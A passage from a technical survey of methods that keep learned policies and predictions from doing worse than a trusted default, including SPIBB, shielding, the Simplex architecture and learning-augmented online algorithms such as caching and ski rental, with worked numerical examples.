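If the system falls back by pairing the default with itself, the user's choice is random and gives the system no information. Deb and colleagues instead pair the default with the option that would provide the most information. Only the better option in a pair counts toward the requirement, so including the default is enough to meet it. For linear utilities, they prove that the requirement holds in every round with high probability, and that the added regret does not grow with the number of rounds.

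In simulations with 50 options per round and α = 0.05, an unrestricted algorithm's total score fell to 84% of the default's and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 rounds. Averaged over 50 runs, the conservative version's score never fell below 99% of the default's. After 10,000 rounds, the conservative version had 1.39 times the regret of the unrestricted algorithm, and always choosing the default had 3.5 times the regret of the conservative version. However, Deb and colleagues used confidence intervals a twentieth as wide as the theorem requires, so the proof does not cover these results.

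The method also requires knowing the default's score, or at least limits on it, which means knowing how often users would prefer the default to the best available option. Because only the better option in each pair counts, the system can meet the requirement while showing a harmful answer next to an acceptable one.

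## From 2015: testing a learned policy against the default before and during use

In a bandit problem, a system can try the alternative in one round and return to the default in the next, because its choices do not affect which cases arrive later. When a controller steers a boat, however, each choice affects where the boat goes next. If a learned controller steers the boat close to a waterfall and the default then takes over, the default has to start from a position it might never have reached by itself. The loss from a bad choice can come many steps later, and going back to the default may not prevent it.

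The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving to each state after taking action a in state s, and a reward for each step. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action in each state. Its value is its expected total reward,

ρ(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

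where the discount factor γ is below 1, so that later rewards count for less. A γ of 0.95 corresponds to planning about 1/(1 − γ) = 20 steps ahead. Higher values are better, so regret to the default policy π_b is ρ(π_b) − ρ(π). Each policy's value depends on the states that it reaches itself, so this is no longer a comparison on the same cases.

### Testing a candidate on the default's records

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, deploy a new policy only if records of earlier runs give enough evidence that it is good:

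1. They put a fifth of the recorded runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. They use the training set to find one candidate policy.
3. They use the test set to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value.
4. If the bound reaches a chosen threshold, they deploy the candidate. Otherwise the program returns "No Solution Found" and the default stays in place.

If the threshold is the default's value, the probability of deploying a policy worse than the default is at most δ, which the user chooses.

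The records come from the default, not the candidate, so each run needs a weight. The weight is the probability that the candidate would have taken the recorded actions, divided by the probability that the default would have. A run that the candidate would produce twice as often therefore counts twice. Multiplying each run's total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, by its weight gives a number X whose average is correct in expectation. With n test runs, the lower bound is

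average of min(X, c) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n)

where V is the sample variance of min(X, c). Capping X at c can only reduce the average, so the bound stays valid, and a lower cap makes the other two terms smaller.

Long runs make the weights extreme. Suppose the default picks one of two actions at random at every step and scores 0.5 on average, while the candidate always takes the first action and scores 0.8. The table shows roughly how many test runs it takes to confirm with the bound, at 95% confidence, that the candidate beats 0.5.

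| Decisions per run | Largest weight | Test runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 130 |
| 5 | 32 | 2,900 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 95,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 97 million |

With 20 decisions, only about one recorded run in a million matches what the candidate would do. A candidate that follows the default half the time is much easier to test, because the average squared weight over ten decisions falls from 1,024 to about 9. Thomas and colleagues search among such mixtures, mainly to avoid overfitting when they have few runs.

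They test only one candidate because each further test on the same data adds another chance of error. Two tests can raise the probability of a wrong approval to 2δ. Repeated updates also increase this probability. The original paper gave an upper limit of 2δ over k updates, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected it to kδ. With δ = 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer guarantees anything.

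The bound also assumes that the environment does not change between recording and deployment. Thomas and colleagues offer two tighter bounds, based on a t-test and on resampling, but these add assumptions that are usually false, so the error rate may exceed δ. In a simulation with 100,000 trials at each sample size, the strict bound never failed, although it was allowed to fail 5% of the time, which suggests that it can require much more data than necessary.

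### Copying the default where data are scarce

High-confidence policy improvement accepts or rejects a policy as a whole. SPIBB, the method in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017), decides separately for each action in each state. It counts how often each pair of state and action occurs in the data. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the default. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with at least N examples.

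For example, suppose the data contain 500 visits to a state and N is 20:

| Action | Examples | Default's probability | Estimated value | SPIBB's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 50% | 5 | 0% |
| B | 150 | 30% | 6 | 99% |
| C | 95 | 19% | 4 | 0% |
| D | 5 | 1% | 9 | 1% |

Based on five examples, an ordinary learner would always choose D. SPIBB chooses D 1% of the time, as the default does, and B the rest of the time, which raises the estimated value by 0.88. This gain does not depend on the estimate for D, because SPIBB and the default choose D equally often.

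The same is true over a sequence of actions. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then following the default, and let d(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to s under the new policy. A standard identity gives

ρ(π) − ρ(π_b) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ (π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)) Q(s, a)

Wherever the new policy copies the default, the difference in probabilities is zero and Q(s, a) drops out. (Later work on untrusted predictions uses estimates of Q as advice.) Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is at most ζ below the default's, where

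ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) √( (2/N) ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ) ) − estimated gain

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and V_max is the largest possible size of the total discounted reward. The policy is a proven improvement if its estimated gain is larger than the first term.

In practice, that term is very large. Wet Chicken, a common benchmark in which a boat tries to stay near a waterfall without going over, has 26 states and 5 actions. With γ = 0.95, 95% confidence and N = 7, a threshold researchers have used for it, the first term is about 220 V_max, although the values of two policies can't differ by more than 2 V_max. Reducing the term to 0.1 V_max would take a threshold of about 34 million examples. The formula explains why copying helps, but it doesn't certify policies trained on realistic amounts of data.

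The case for SPIBB in practice is therefore mostly experimental. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets for each set-up and report that SPIBB did better than the alternatives on both the average result and the average of the worst 1%. A variant that can lower the probability of a rarely seen action, but not raise it, was even safer in their tests, although it has no proven guarantee. SPIBB handles long runs better than importance weighting because its error term grows in proportion to the planning horizon, while importance weighting needs exponentially more data. But SPIBB needs a finite list of states, or some substitute for the counts.

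Two later versions relax the rule. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the yes-or-no threshold with a limit on how far the policy can move from the default, and the limit tightens as uncertainty grows. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) handles defaults that nobody has written down, such as the habits of human operators. It estimates the default from the data and still proves a guarantee relative to the true default.

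### When the default is not safe either

SPIBB copies the default's mistakes along with its good choices. A shield addresses this by blocking any action not known to be safe enough. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from the same records that SPIBB uses. They assume that the unsafe states, the target states and the possible transitions are known, but not the transitions' probabilities.

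For each possible transition, the method calculates a range that should contain its true probability. It then calculates each action's chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst probabilities within these ranges and the safest possible actions afterwards. The shield allows the action if this chance is above 1 − θ. The method shares the default's probability of taking blocked actions equally among the allowed ones, and SPIBB then improves on this shielded default. If every state has at least one allowed action, then with probability at least 1 − δ all the allowed actions meet this limit under the true probabilities.

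This guarantee applies to each action separately and ignores risks already taken, so the total risk can exceed θ. Suppose θ = 0.2 and an action has a 10% chance of disaster but otherwise leaves the system unchanged, with a perfectly safe action still available. The shield allows the risky action every time, so a policy that takes it ten times in a row has a 65% chance of disaster.

The ranges are also wide when data are scarce. With 500 possible transitions and δ = 10%, seven examples of an action give a margin of 0.81 on either side of each estimate, which rules out very little. A thousand examples reduce the margin to 0.07. If no action in a state meets the limit, the program allows the one that comes closest and any that are nearly as good, but the theorem no longer applies.

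Galesloot and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times on four benchmarks, the largest a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states. Shielding helped most with small data sets and made little difference with large ones. In Pacman, the average of the worst ten shielded runs was better than the average of all the unshielded runs at every data set size. However, the default was half random in three benchmarks and 95% random in the fourth, Wet Chicken. A shield has much more to correct in such defaults than in one that an operator already trusts.

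### The Simplex architecture

The methods so far decide before deployment what the system may do. An alternative is to let the learned controller run and switch to the default when problems arise. Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes such a design, known as the Simplex architecture. It switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one (Crenshaw, 2008). The high-assurance controller serves as the default and is simple enough for engineers to analyse fully.

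The design depends on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Before each control period, a monitor checks whether the system would still be in this region at the end of the period, whatever the learned controller did. If so, the learned controller acts; otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

The proof is by induction. The system starts in the recoverable region. In each period, either the monitor has established that the system will stay there or the simple controller keeps it there, so the system never leaves. This guarantee depends only on the boundary at which the monitor switches, not on how the learned controller works or how well it was trained.

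Suppose a vehicle approaches a wall at 20 metres per second, and the simple controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so any distance of at least 40 metres is recoverable at this speed. But the monitor checks only every half second, and between checks the learned controller could accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared. The vehicle would cover 10.4 metres and reach 21.5 metres per second, from which it needs 46.2 metres to stop. The monitor must switch to the simple controller if the distance at a check is below 56.6 metres.

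If the designer sets the boundary at 40 metres instead, the monitor may let the learned controller continue when the vehicle is 40.1 metres from the wall. Half a second later, the simple controller takes over with 29.7 metres left, brakes as intended, and hits the wall at about 13 metres per second. The vehicle can also crash with the correct boundary if the model is wrong. For example, if a wet road reduces braking to 4 metres per second squared, a vehicle just outside 56.6 metres at the last check can hit the wall at nearly 10 metres per second.

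A larger safety margin protects against such errors, but the simple controller then takes over more often, so the system benefits less from the learned one. Simplex also prevents only the failures that the monitor checks for. A learned controller that stops 100 metres from the wall and stays there passes every check, so its regret to the default, measured in reward, can still be large. Someone must also calculate the region in advance. This is impossible in an unknown environment with irreversible mistakes, where an agent may have to ask a mentor instead.

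*Multi-CALF* (Malaniya, Bolychev and colleagues, 2025) limits how often the learned policy can act, using a probability that shrinks over time, instead of calculating a boundary. With the paper's settings, the learned policy acts in at most 80 steps on average, however long the run. After its last step, the other policy stays in control and reaches the goal with its usual probability. But the proof assumes that this other policy can reach the goal from *every* state. If some states are unrecoverable, even one step by the learned policy may put the goal out of reach. In a test on a simulated hopping robot, the combination scored 1,719 on average, against 1,684 and 1,632 for the two policies alone. The policy assumed to reach the goal was trained with PPO, a standard method that the paper lists among those without rigorous stability guarantees.

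Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, blend the two controllers' actions instead of switching between them. The safe controller's share starts close to 1 and falls in states where the learned controller has had enough training. They prove that the blended policy's value differs from the safe controller's by at most a constant times the learned controller's share times the distance between the two actions. Blending suits insulin doses, since a dose between two reasonable ones is usually reasonable too, but it suits steering less well, since averaging a path to the left of a rock with one to the right leads into the rock.

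### Runtime protection for network controllers

Many learned controllers run in systems too complicated for anyone to calculate a recoverable region. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) look for failures by experiment and then write rules to prevent them. They tested three controllers: Sage, which sets how fast a computer sends data; Pensieve, which chooses video quality; and Park, which assigns jobs to servers.

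Their program, ReGuard, searches for network conditions in which the learned controller does much worse than the best of several conventional methods. This comparison excludes conditions so bad that every method fails. In the conditions ReGuard found, Sage fell short by 63.8% on average and Park by 43.5%, compared with 1.7% and 0.3% on normal traffic. The search revealed that when many small jobs arrived, Park sent 97.3% of them to slow servers while fast ones stood idle. A simple rule that picks the server with the earliest completion time sent 81.1% of the same jobs to fast servers.

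ReGuard then compares the two sets of actions step by step and derives rules that make the controller back off or push harder when certain measurements are above or below set levels. When no rule applies, the learned controller acts as usual. The first set of rules reduced the gaps by 79–85%. On normal traffic, the protected controllers did slightly better than before, while retraining on the difficult conditions often made them worse. Hè and colleagues then repeated the search on the protected controllers and added what it found to the data for new rules. After three rounds, Sage's average gap in the conditions the search found had fallen to 3.8%.

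That figure is a lower bound on Sage's worst-case loss, because the search may have missed worse cases. Hè and colleagues prove that the true worst case exceeds the one they find by at most the sum of two errors, one from an imperfect search and one from conventional methods that fall short of the optimum, but their theorem does not give the size of either error. Unlike Simplex, which hands control to a trusted method, ReGuard adjusts the learned controller's action, so it has no guarantee from a default method.

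### A learned corrector against a simple retreat

A protective component can also be learned, and it then needs to be compared with a simple alternative too. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* for π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They froze the model's weights and ran it on four simulated tasks.

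When a monitor detects that the arm has stalled, a small neural network takes control for 40 steps and then hands it back. Sheng and colleagues trained this corrector on successful rescues by a planner that had access to the simulator's full state. The simple alternative is a script that moves the arm back to where it was 120 steps earlier. They ran 972 pairs of trials per task, with and without the corrector, and repeated the trials without any correction as a placebo.

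The placebo matters because π0.5 chooses its movements partly at random. On the one task where correction helped, hitting a block with a hammer, the corrector turned 63.5% of failures into successes, but running the same trial again without it did so for 43.2%. Randomness also causes regressions. Of the trials that had succeeded, 29.1% failed with correction, but 36.8% failed on a plain repeat, so the 29.1% is not evidence that correction did harm.

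If b is the model's success rate without correction, the net change is

share of failures rescued × (1 − b) − share of successes broken × b

With b = 54%, this gives 0.635 × 0.46 − 0.291 × 0.54, a gain of 13.5 percentage points (95% interval 9.4 to 17.7). By the same formula, correction is harder to justify for a better model, because such a model has fewer failures to fix and more successes to undo. On the other three tasks, the changes were +0.6, +2.3 and −0.8 points, none distinguishable from zero.

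On the hammer task, the scripted retreat raised success by 14.9 points when the same monitor triggered it, and by 15.3 when a plain timer triggered it at step 148. Sheng and colleagues detected no difference between the retreat and the corrector, but they don't claim the two are equivalent because the results did not consistently meet the 5-point margin they had set in advance. Pausing the arm changed success by less than 2 points, and letting the planner take over at every alarm reduced it by about 15.

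They also changed one part of the corrector's design at a time, with 648 pairs on each of three tasks:

| Change | Effect on success, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Train on all 175 rescues, not just the 87 that passed a check of whether they were needed | −1.0 |
| Train on a random 87 rescues (two draws) | −2.5, −1.8 |
| Replace the monitor with a timer | −2.2 |
| Use only rescues from the planner's simplest method | −2.4 |
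| Correct for 20 steps instead of 40 | −1.5 |
| Correct for 80 steps instead of 40 | −4.2 |
| Train on four tasks instead of three | −3.2 |

Only the last two changes were clearly harmful, and the others met the 5-point standard for equivalence. Most of the elaborate parts therefore had little detectable benefit in this experiment.

The evidence comes from one model in one simulator, and mostly from one task. The retreat is also not a default in the Simplex sense, because it returns control to the same model without any proof that the arm can recover. On one of the other tasks, the retreat made otherwise successful trials fail 12.6 points more often than the placebo, though the interval ran from 0.8 to 24.2. In simulation the result is a failed trial, but Sheng and colleagues warn that a badly timed retreat by a real arm could cause a collision.

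## From 2018: online algorithms that use untrusted predictions

The learned controllers in the last section choose actions directly. A learned model can instead predict something about the future, such as how long a job will run, and a conventional algorithm can use the prediction to make decisions. That algorithm must be designed to handle predictions of unknown accuracy.

Researchers study this question for online problems, in which an algorithm must make decisions before the whole input is available. Caching is a standard example. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds k pages of data. When a program requests a page that is not in the cache (a miss), the computer fetches it and, if the cache is full, removes another page. The best page to remove is the one that will be requested furthest in the future, but those requests are not known in advance.

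The usual measure is the competitive ratio. An algorithm has ratio c if, on every input,

algorithm's cost ≤ c × lowest possible cost in hindsight

Many definitions also allow a fixed additive constant. For caching, no deterministic algorithm has a ratio below k, and the best randomised ones have a ratio of order log k. The optimum in hindsight costs no more than any default, so an algorithm with ratio c costs at most c times as much as any default.

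### Consistency and robustness

Lykouris and Vassilvitskii (2018), in *Competitive caching with machine learned advice*, made the competitive ratio a function of the prediction error. The ratio when the error is zero is the algorithm's consistency. The highest ratio for any error, however large, is what most later papers call its robustness. (Lykouris and Vassilvitskii used "robust" for a ratio that rises slowly with the error.)

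An algorithm that always follows its predictions can have perfect consistency and no robustness. In one of their examples, the cache holds two pages. The program requests page a once, then alternates between b and c for 100 requests, and repeats this pattern. The predictor is right about 99 of every 101 requests, but each time a appears, it predicts that a will return almost immediately. The algorithm keeps a in the cache, so it misses all 100 requests for b and c. An optimal algorithm misses two requests per repetition, so the ratio of misses is 50. Discarding pages whose predicted time has passed does not solve the problem, because that rule fails on a different sequence.

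Their own algorithm, Predictive Marker, works in phases. It marks each page when the program requests it, and removes only unmarked pages until every page in the cache has a mark. This alone keeps the ratio at or below k. Among the unmarked pages, it removes the one with the latest predicted return. If the program requests that page again in the same phase, the algorithm must remove another, and these removals form a chain. Once a chain is longer than H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, the algorithm picks the rest of that chain's removals at random. The ratio is then at most 2 with perfect predictions and at most 4H_k with any predictions, or about 21 for a cache of 100 pages.

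Lykouris and Vassilvitskii tested Predictive Marker with a published prediction model on check-ins from a social network and trips from a bicycle-sharing scheme. It did slightly better than the usual default, which removes the least recently used page, with ratios of 1.27 and 1.81 against 1.28 and 1.86. Following the same predictions blindly did much worse, with ratios of 2.05 and 2.02. The tested version never switched to random removals, so its proven limit was k instead of 4H_k.

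### Ski rental

*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; a corrected version of a 2018 paper) applies the same idea to a simpler problem. A skier can rent skis for 1 per day or buy them for b, without knowing how many days they will ski. Companies face the same choice between renting cloud servers and buying machines.

Let b = 100 and let x be the true number of days. In hindsight, the lowest cost is the smaller of x and 100. Without a prediction, the best deterministic rule is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. On a trip of 100 days or more, this break-even rule costs 99 + 100 = 199 and the optimum costs 100, so the ratio is 1.99, or about 2. Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, credit the factor of 2 to a 1988 paper.

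Suppose a model predicts that the skier will stay for y days. Under the naive rule, the skier buys at once if y is at least 100 and otherwise rents every day. This is optimal when the prediction is right, but if the model predicts 50 days and the skier stays for 10,000, the skier pays 10,000 instead of 100.

Kumar and colleagues let the prediction move the purchase day without removing it. Their rule has a parameter λ between 0 and 1:

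- If y ≥ b, buy at the start of day λb, rounded up.
- If y < b, buy at the start of day b/λ, rounded up.

With λ = 0.5, the skier buys on day 50 after a long prediction and on day 200 after a short one.

When the prediction is right, a skier on a long trip pays 49 days' rent plus the purchase price, a total of 149, while the optimum is 100. On a short trip, the skier only rents, which is optimal. The consistency is therefore 1.49, just under the general bound of 1 + λ = 1.5.

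If the model predicts a long trip and the skiing ends on day 50, the skier pays 149 for a trip that would have cost 50 in rent, a ratio of 2.98. If the model predicts a short trip and the skiing continues to day 200 or beyond, the skier pays 199 + 100 = 299 instead of 100, a ratio of 2.99. Any other wrong prediction gives a lower ratio, so the robustness is within the general bound of 1 + 1/λ = 3.

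Small errors also do limited harm. If η is the difference between the predicted and true number of days, the ratio is at most 1 + λ + η / ((1 − λ) × optimum). With a prediction of 105 days and a trip of 95, the bound is 1.71 and the actual ratio is 149/95 = 1.57.

The next table shows how the bounds change with λ. The last two columns are for a randomised version, which draws the purchase day from a distribution that depends on the prediction. Its bounds apply to the expected cost.

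| λ | Purchase day after a long / short prediction | Consistency | Robustness | Consistency, randomised | Robustness, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 / 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 | 1.05 | 11.7 |
| 0.25 | 25 / 400 | 1.25 | 5 | 1.13 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 50 / 200 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.27 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 80 / 125 | 1.8 | 2.25 | 1.45 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 100 / 100 | 2 | 2 | 1.58 | 1.61 |

At λ = 1 the prediction has no effect and the deterministic rule is the break-even rule. Going from 0.5 to 0.1 improves the good case by 0.4 and worsens the bad case by 8, so very small values make sense only for someone who is nearly certain of the predictor. (Wei and Zhang use λ in the opposite direction, so figures from different papers need care.)

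An operator who already uses the break-even rule will want to know the regret to that default. With λ = 0.5, a correct prediction of a long trip saves 199 − 149 = 50. A wrong prediction of a long trip loses at most 99, when the skiing stops on day 50, and a wrong prediction of a short trip loses at most 100. So regret to the default is at most 100 on every trip, wherever the trips and predictions come from. If every wrong prediction of a long trip loses the full 99, such predictions have to be right about two times in three to be worth using. With λ = 0.1, the limit on regret rises to 900.

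Many learned models output a probability instead of a number of days. *Optimal Algorithms for Ski Rental with Soft Machine-Learned Predictions* (2019) constructs a randomised rule for a model that estimates the chance that the trip will be short.

### When each switch has a cost

The ski rental rule is specific to one problem. A more general approach switches between a learned algorithm and a default without changing either, but switching may itself add substantially to the loss. For example, two caching algorithms will usually have different pages in the cache, so switching between them means fetching the missing pages.

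*Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions* (Antoniadis, Coester and colleagues, 2020) studies this for metrical task systems, a broad class of online problems. The system is in some state, such as a particular set of cached pages. At each step it receives the cost of each state, then stays or moves, and a move costs the distance between the two states.

The system simulates both algorithms on the same input and follows one at a time. It follows the learned algorithm until that algorithm's simulated cost reaches 1, then the default until its simulated cost reaches 2, then the learned algorithm until 4, doubling the limit at each switch. The system's total cost is at most 9 times the lower of the two algorithms' costs.

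To see why, let M be the current limit. Both algorithms started in the same state, so moving from one's state to the other's costs at most the sum of what the two have spent so far. A completed stage with limit C therefore costs at most C + C/2, including the switch into it. Adding up all the stages gives

total cost ≤ 2M + current algorithm's cost

If the current algorithm has the lower cost, its cost had already reached M/4 when the system last switched away from it. So 2M is at most 8 times its cost, and the total is at most 9 times its cost. If the other algorithm has the lower cost, that cost is at least M/2 and the current algorithm's cost is at most M, so the total is at most 3M, which is at most 6 times the lower cost.

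Fiat, Rabani and Ravid published this rule in 1994 for moving servers between requests. It resembles looking for a gap in a fence without knowing whether to go left or right, by walking back and forth and doubling the distance each time. With m algorithms and limits that grow by the best factor, the constant is at most about 5.4m. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii also get a constant of 9 for caching, with a version that switches whenever the algorithm in use has had twice as many cache misses as the other.

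A factor of 9 is a weak guarantee for an operator with a good default. Even with perfect predictions, the combination's guaranteed competitive ratio is no better than 9, so it can improve on the default's guarantee only if the default's ratio is above 9. That is possible for a large cache but not for ski rental. The combination can perform much better than its guarantee. In a small test problem where the default has a ratio of 3, Antoniadis and colleagues found that the combination did about as well as the better of its two parts.

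Randomisation reduces the factor to almost 1. Blum and Burch showed in 2000 that a method like Hedge has an expected cost of at most (1 + ε) times the best algorithm's, plus a constant of order D/ε, where D is the largest possible cost of a switch.

All of these results require calculating what each algorithm would have done and the loss it would have incurred. A caching system can do this because the requests do not depend on what is in the cache, but a robot cannot simulate the default in the same way because its own movements change what it encounters next.

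### Keeping the default's ratio intact

Even with a factor of 1.01, the system can fall further and further behind the default. Daniely and Mansour remove this factor in *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* (2019). Their combined algorithm has the same competitive ratio as the default, and its expected cost exceeds the default's by at most D, however long it runs. It also has low regret relative to the best fixed state over every interval of time.

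They start from Kapralov and Panigrahy's algorithm, which has almost no regret to one expert, and add a penalty for switching. The simplest case has two algorithms, one learned and one default, and T rounds, with a penalty of 1 for each switch. The system keeps a score for the learned algorithm. After each round, it shrinks the score slightly and adds the default's loss minus the learned algorithm's loss. The probability of following the learned algorithm is zero when the score is zero or below, and rises smoothly to 1 as the score grows.

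The chance of a switch in any round equals the change in this probability, so a gentle slope keeps switches rare. Daniely and Mansour choose the slope so that the shrinking of the score offsets the losses from switching, except for a small amount Z per round. With Z = 1/T, the remainder adds up to 1 over T rounds, which is the bound on regret to the default.

The bound on regret to the learned algorithm is much larger. For 10,000 rounds with losses between 0 and 1, their formula gives about 2,400 when a switch costs 1, compared with 607 for (A,B)-Prod when switches are free. When a switch costs 10, it gives about 8,200, which is hardly better than the maximum regret of 10,000 from never using the learned algorithm.

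To obtain low regret on every interval, they add about log₂ T learning algorithms, each designed for a different interval length. They combine the default with the first algorithm, treat the result as the default when they add the second, and so on, so the original default stays protected.

The proof assumes bounded losses, a known number of rounds and an adversary who fixes the input in advance. The result also depends on the type of problem. Daniely and Mansour's systems have a finite number of states and see each loss before they move. *A Tale of Two Metrics* (2015) proves that in certain problems with a continuous range of decisions, no algorithm can have both a constant competitive ratio and regret that grows more slowly than T, even when all costs are linear.

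### Consulting one heuristic at a time

Simulating every algorithm can take a lot of computation when some of them are large learned models. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors* (Coşa and Eliáš, 2025) lets the system consult only one heuristic at each step. The system still receives the input, such as the requested page, but it receives the current state of only the heuristic it consults.

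This is harder than an ordinary bandit problem, because a single answer does not reveal what the heuristic paid. Its cost at step t is

cost of its state at t + distance from its state at t − 1

so the system must ask the same heuristic twice in a row. In caching, the distance is the whole cost: every sensible algorithm ends each step with the requested page in the cache, and the algorithms differ only in how many pages they had to fetch. Dividing time into fixed blocks and following one heuristic per block, a standard bandit method, doesn't work either. An adversary can make every heuristic move only at the boundaries between blocks, where the system never sees the cost.

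Coşa and Eliáš alternate between following the heuristic that looks best and testing others. While testing, the system sometimes moves to a state that no heuristic suggested. If the best heuristic costs C in total, the system's expected cost is at most C plus a term of order C^(2/3). They prove that no method can reduce that term by more than a logarithmic factor.

Ignoring constants, the extra cost is about 100 (10%) when C is 1,000 and about 10,000 (1%) when C is a million. With full feedback, it is of order √C, or about 32 and 1,000 for the same values of C. If the default is among the heuristics, the system's competitive ratio approaches the default's or a better one as the costs grow. But the method assumes that the heuristics' states are fixed in advance, regardless of what the system does. It also treats all heuristics alike, so its regret to the default can keep growing, unlike that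 of Daniely and Mansour's method.

### Advice from a learned policy

*Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2023) extends consistency and robustness to Markov decision processes whose costs and transitions can change over time. The system has only one run, in which it can use a default policy with a known guarantee and a learned policy without one. The paper measures performance by the system's expected total cost divided by the lowest expected total cost any policy could achieve. ROB is an upper bound on this ratio when the system follows only the default policy.

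Their method, PROP, takes the learned policy's action if it is within a permitted distance of the default's. Otherwise it takes the nearest action within that distance. Their two versions differ in how the system sets the distance.

In the first version, the system receives only the learned policy's proposed action, and it goes a fixed fraction λ of the way from the default's action to the learned one. If the default would set a heater to 20 degrees, the learned policy proposes 30 and λ = 0.5, the system chooses 25. λ stays the same even if one of the policies has been perfect for thousands of steps. The consistency is 1 plus a term proportional to 1 − λ, and the robustness is ROB plus a term proportional to λ, so improving one worsens the other. Li and colleagues prove that this version of PROP cannot avoid the trade-off, but they do not rule out a better method that also receives only actions.

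In the second version, the learned policy also reveals its Q-values, its estimates of the total remaining cost after each possible action. The system can compare these with what happens. After each step it computes

surprise = cost just paid + new estimate of the remaining cost − previous estimate

If the learned policy estimated a remaining cost of 50, the step cost 8, and the new estimate is 47, the surprise is 8 + 47 − 50 = 5. The system adds up the surprises, multiplies the sum by a constant and subtracts the result from the distance between the two proposed actions. If the difference is positive, the system may move up to that distance from the default. When the estimates are accurate, the surprises average zero and the system keeps following the learned policy. When costs keep exceeding the estimates, it returns to the default. According to the theorem, the right constant gives a consistency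 of 1 and a robustness that approaches ROB as the run gets longer.

The theorem makes three assumptions. First, a small change in state or action must change the cost of a step only slightly. Second, the learned estimates must change gradually with the action. The third and most demanding assumption is that the default recovers from disturbances. If it starts from a somewhat different state, the resulting differences, summed over all later steps, must stay within a constant multiple of the initial difference. Li and colleagues show that some standard controllers for linear systems satisfy this third assumption. The boat near a waterfall violates it, because the default cannot bring the boat back once it has gone over.

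Even with all three assumptions, the surprise test can fail to detect that the learned policy is worse than the default. Suppose there is a single state in which the default's action costs 1 per step and the learned policy's action costs 2. The learned estimates are exactly right about the learned policy's action but wrongly rate the default's action as slightly worse. Every step then costs what the estimates predicted, so the surprise is always zero and the system incurs twice the default's cost for the whole run. The default is optimal here, so ROB is 1, but the system's ratio stays at 2. The system never tries the default's action, which would expose the error, so the robustness claim seems to need a further condition.

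## From 2019: asking a mentor when mistakes cannot be undone

An agent usually learns what an action does by trying it, but in an unknown environment, a single trial may be a mistake it cannot undo. If nobody can calculate a recoverable region in advance, the agent can still ask a mentor, a trusted person or policy that shows what it would do in the current state.

The agent can run the earlier defaults by itself, but it has to ask a mentor for help, and each question takes the mentor's time. An agent that asks in every round has no regret relative to the mentor, but it never becomes able to work alone. Researchers therefore try to limit both the regret and the number of questions, or queries.

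### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the basic difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 in every later round, and the other to a state that gives 0. The agent can't leave either state, and nothing distinguishes the two actions beforehand.

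Suppose the run lasts T rounds and the agent takes action 1 with probability p. If action 1 leads to Heaven, the agent's expected regret against the best policy is (1 − p)(T − 1). If action 1 leads to Hell, it is p(T − 1). The two add up to T − 1, so in at least one of these environments the agent loses, in expectation, at least half of what it could have earned. Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 5,000. A better learning algorithm doesn't help, because the agent has to choose before it gets any feedback.

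The example is older than the recent work on mentors. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* describes an environment where the first output decides between heaven and hell, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* uses a pair of such environments to show that no single agent can do well in both.

A known default lets the agent avoid Hell, but the agent still has no safe way to find Heaven. Suppose a third action gives 0.5 in every round, and the agent knows this. If it always takes that action, its regret relative to this default is zero. If it tries an unknown action in the first round and lands in Hell, it loses about 5,000 relative to the default. To keep its expected regret relative to the default within 10 in every case, it can try an unknown action with a probability of at most 0.2%, so it will almost certainly miss Heaven.

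### Regret on the agent's own states

Some definitions of regret make this problem disappear. Let sₜ and aₜ be the agent's state and action in round t, let π be the reference policy, and let s′ₜ be the state that π would have reached by itself. There are two ways to compare rewards:

regret on the agent's own states = Σₜ r(sₜ, π(sₜ)) − Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)

regret on separate states = Σₜ r(s′ₜ, π(s′ₜ)) − Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)

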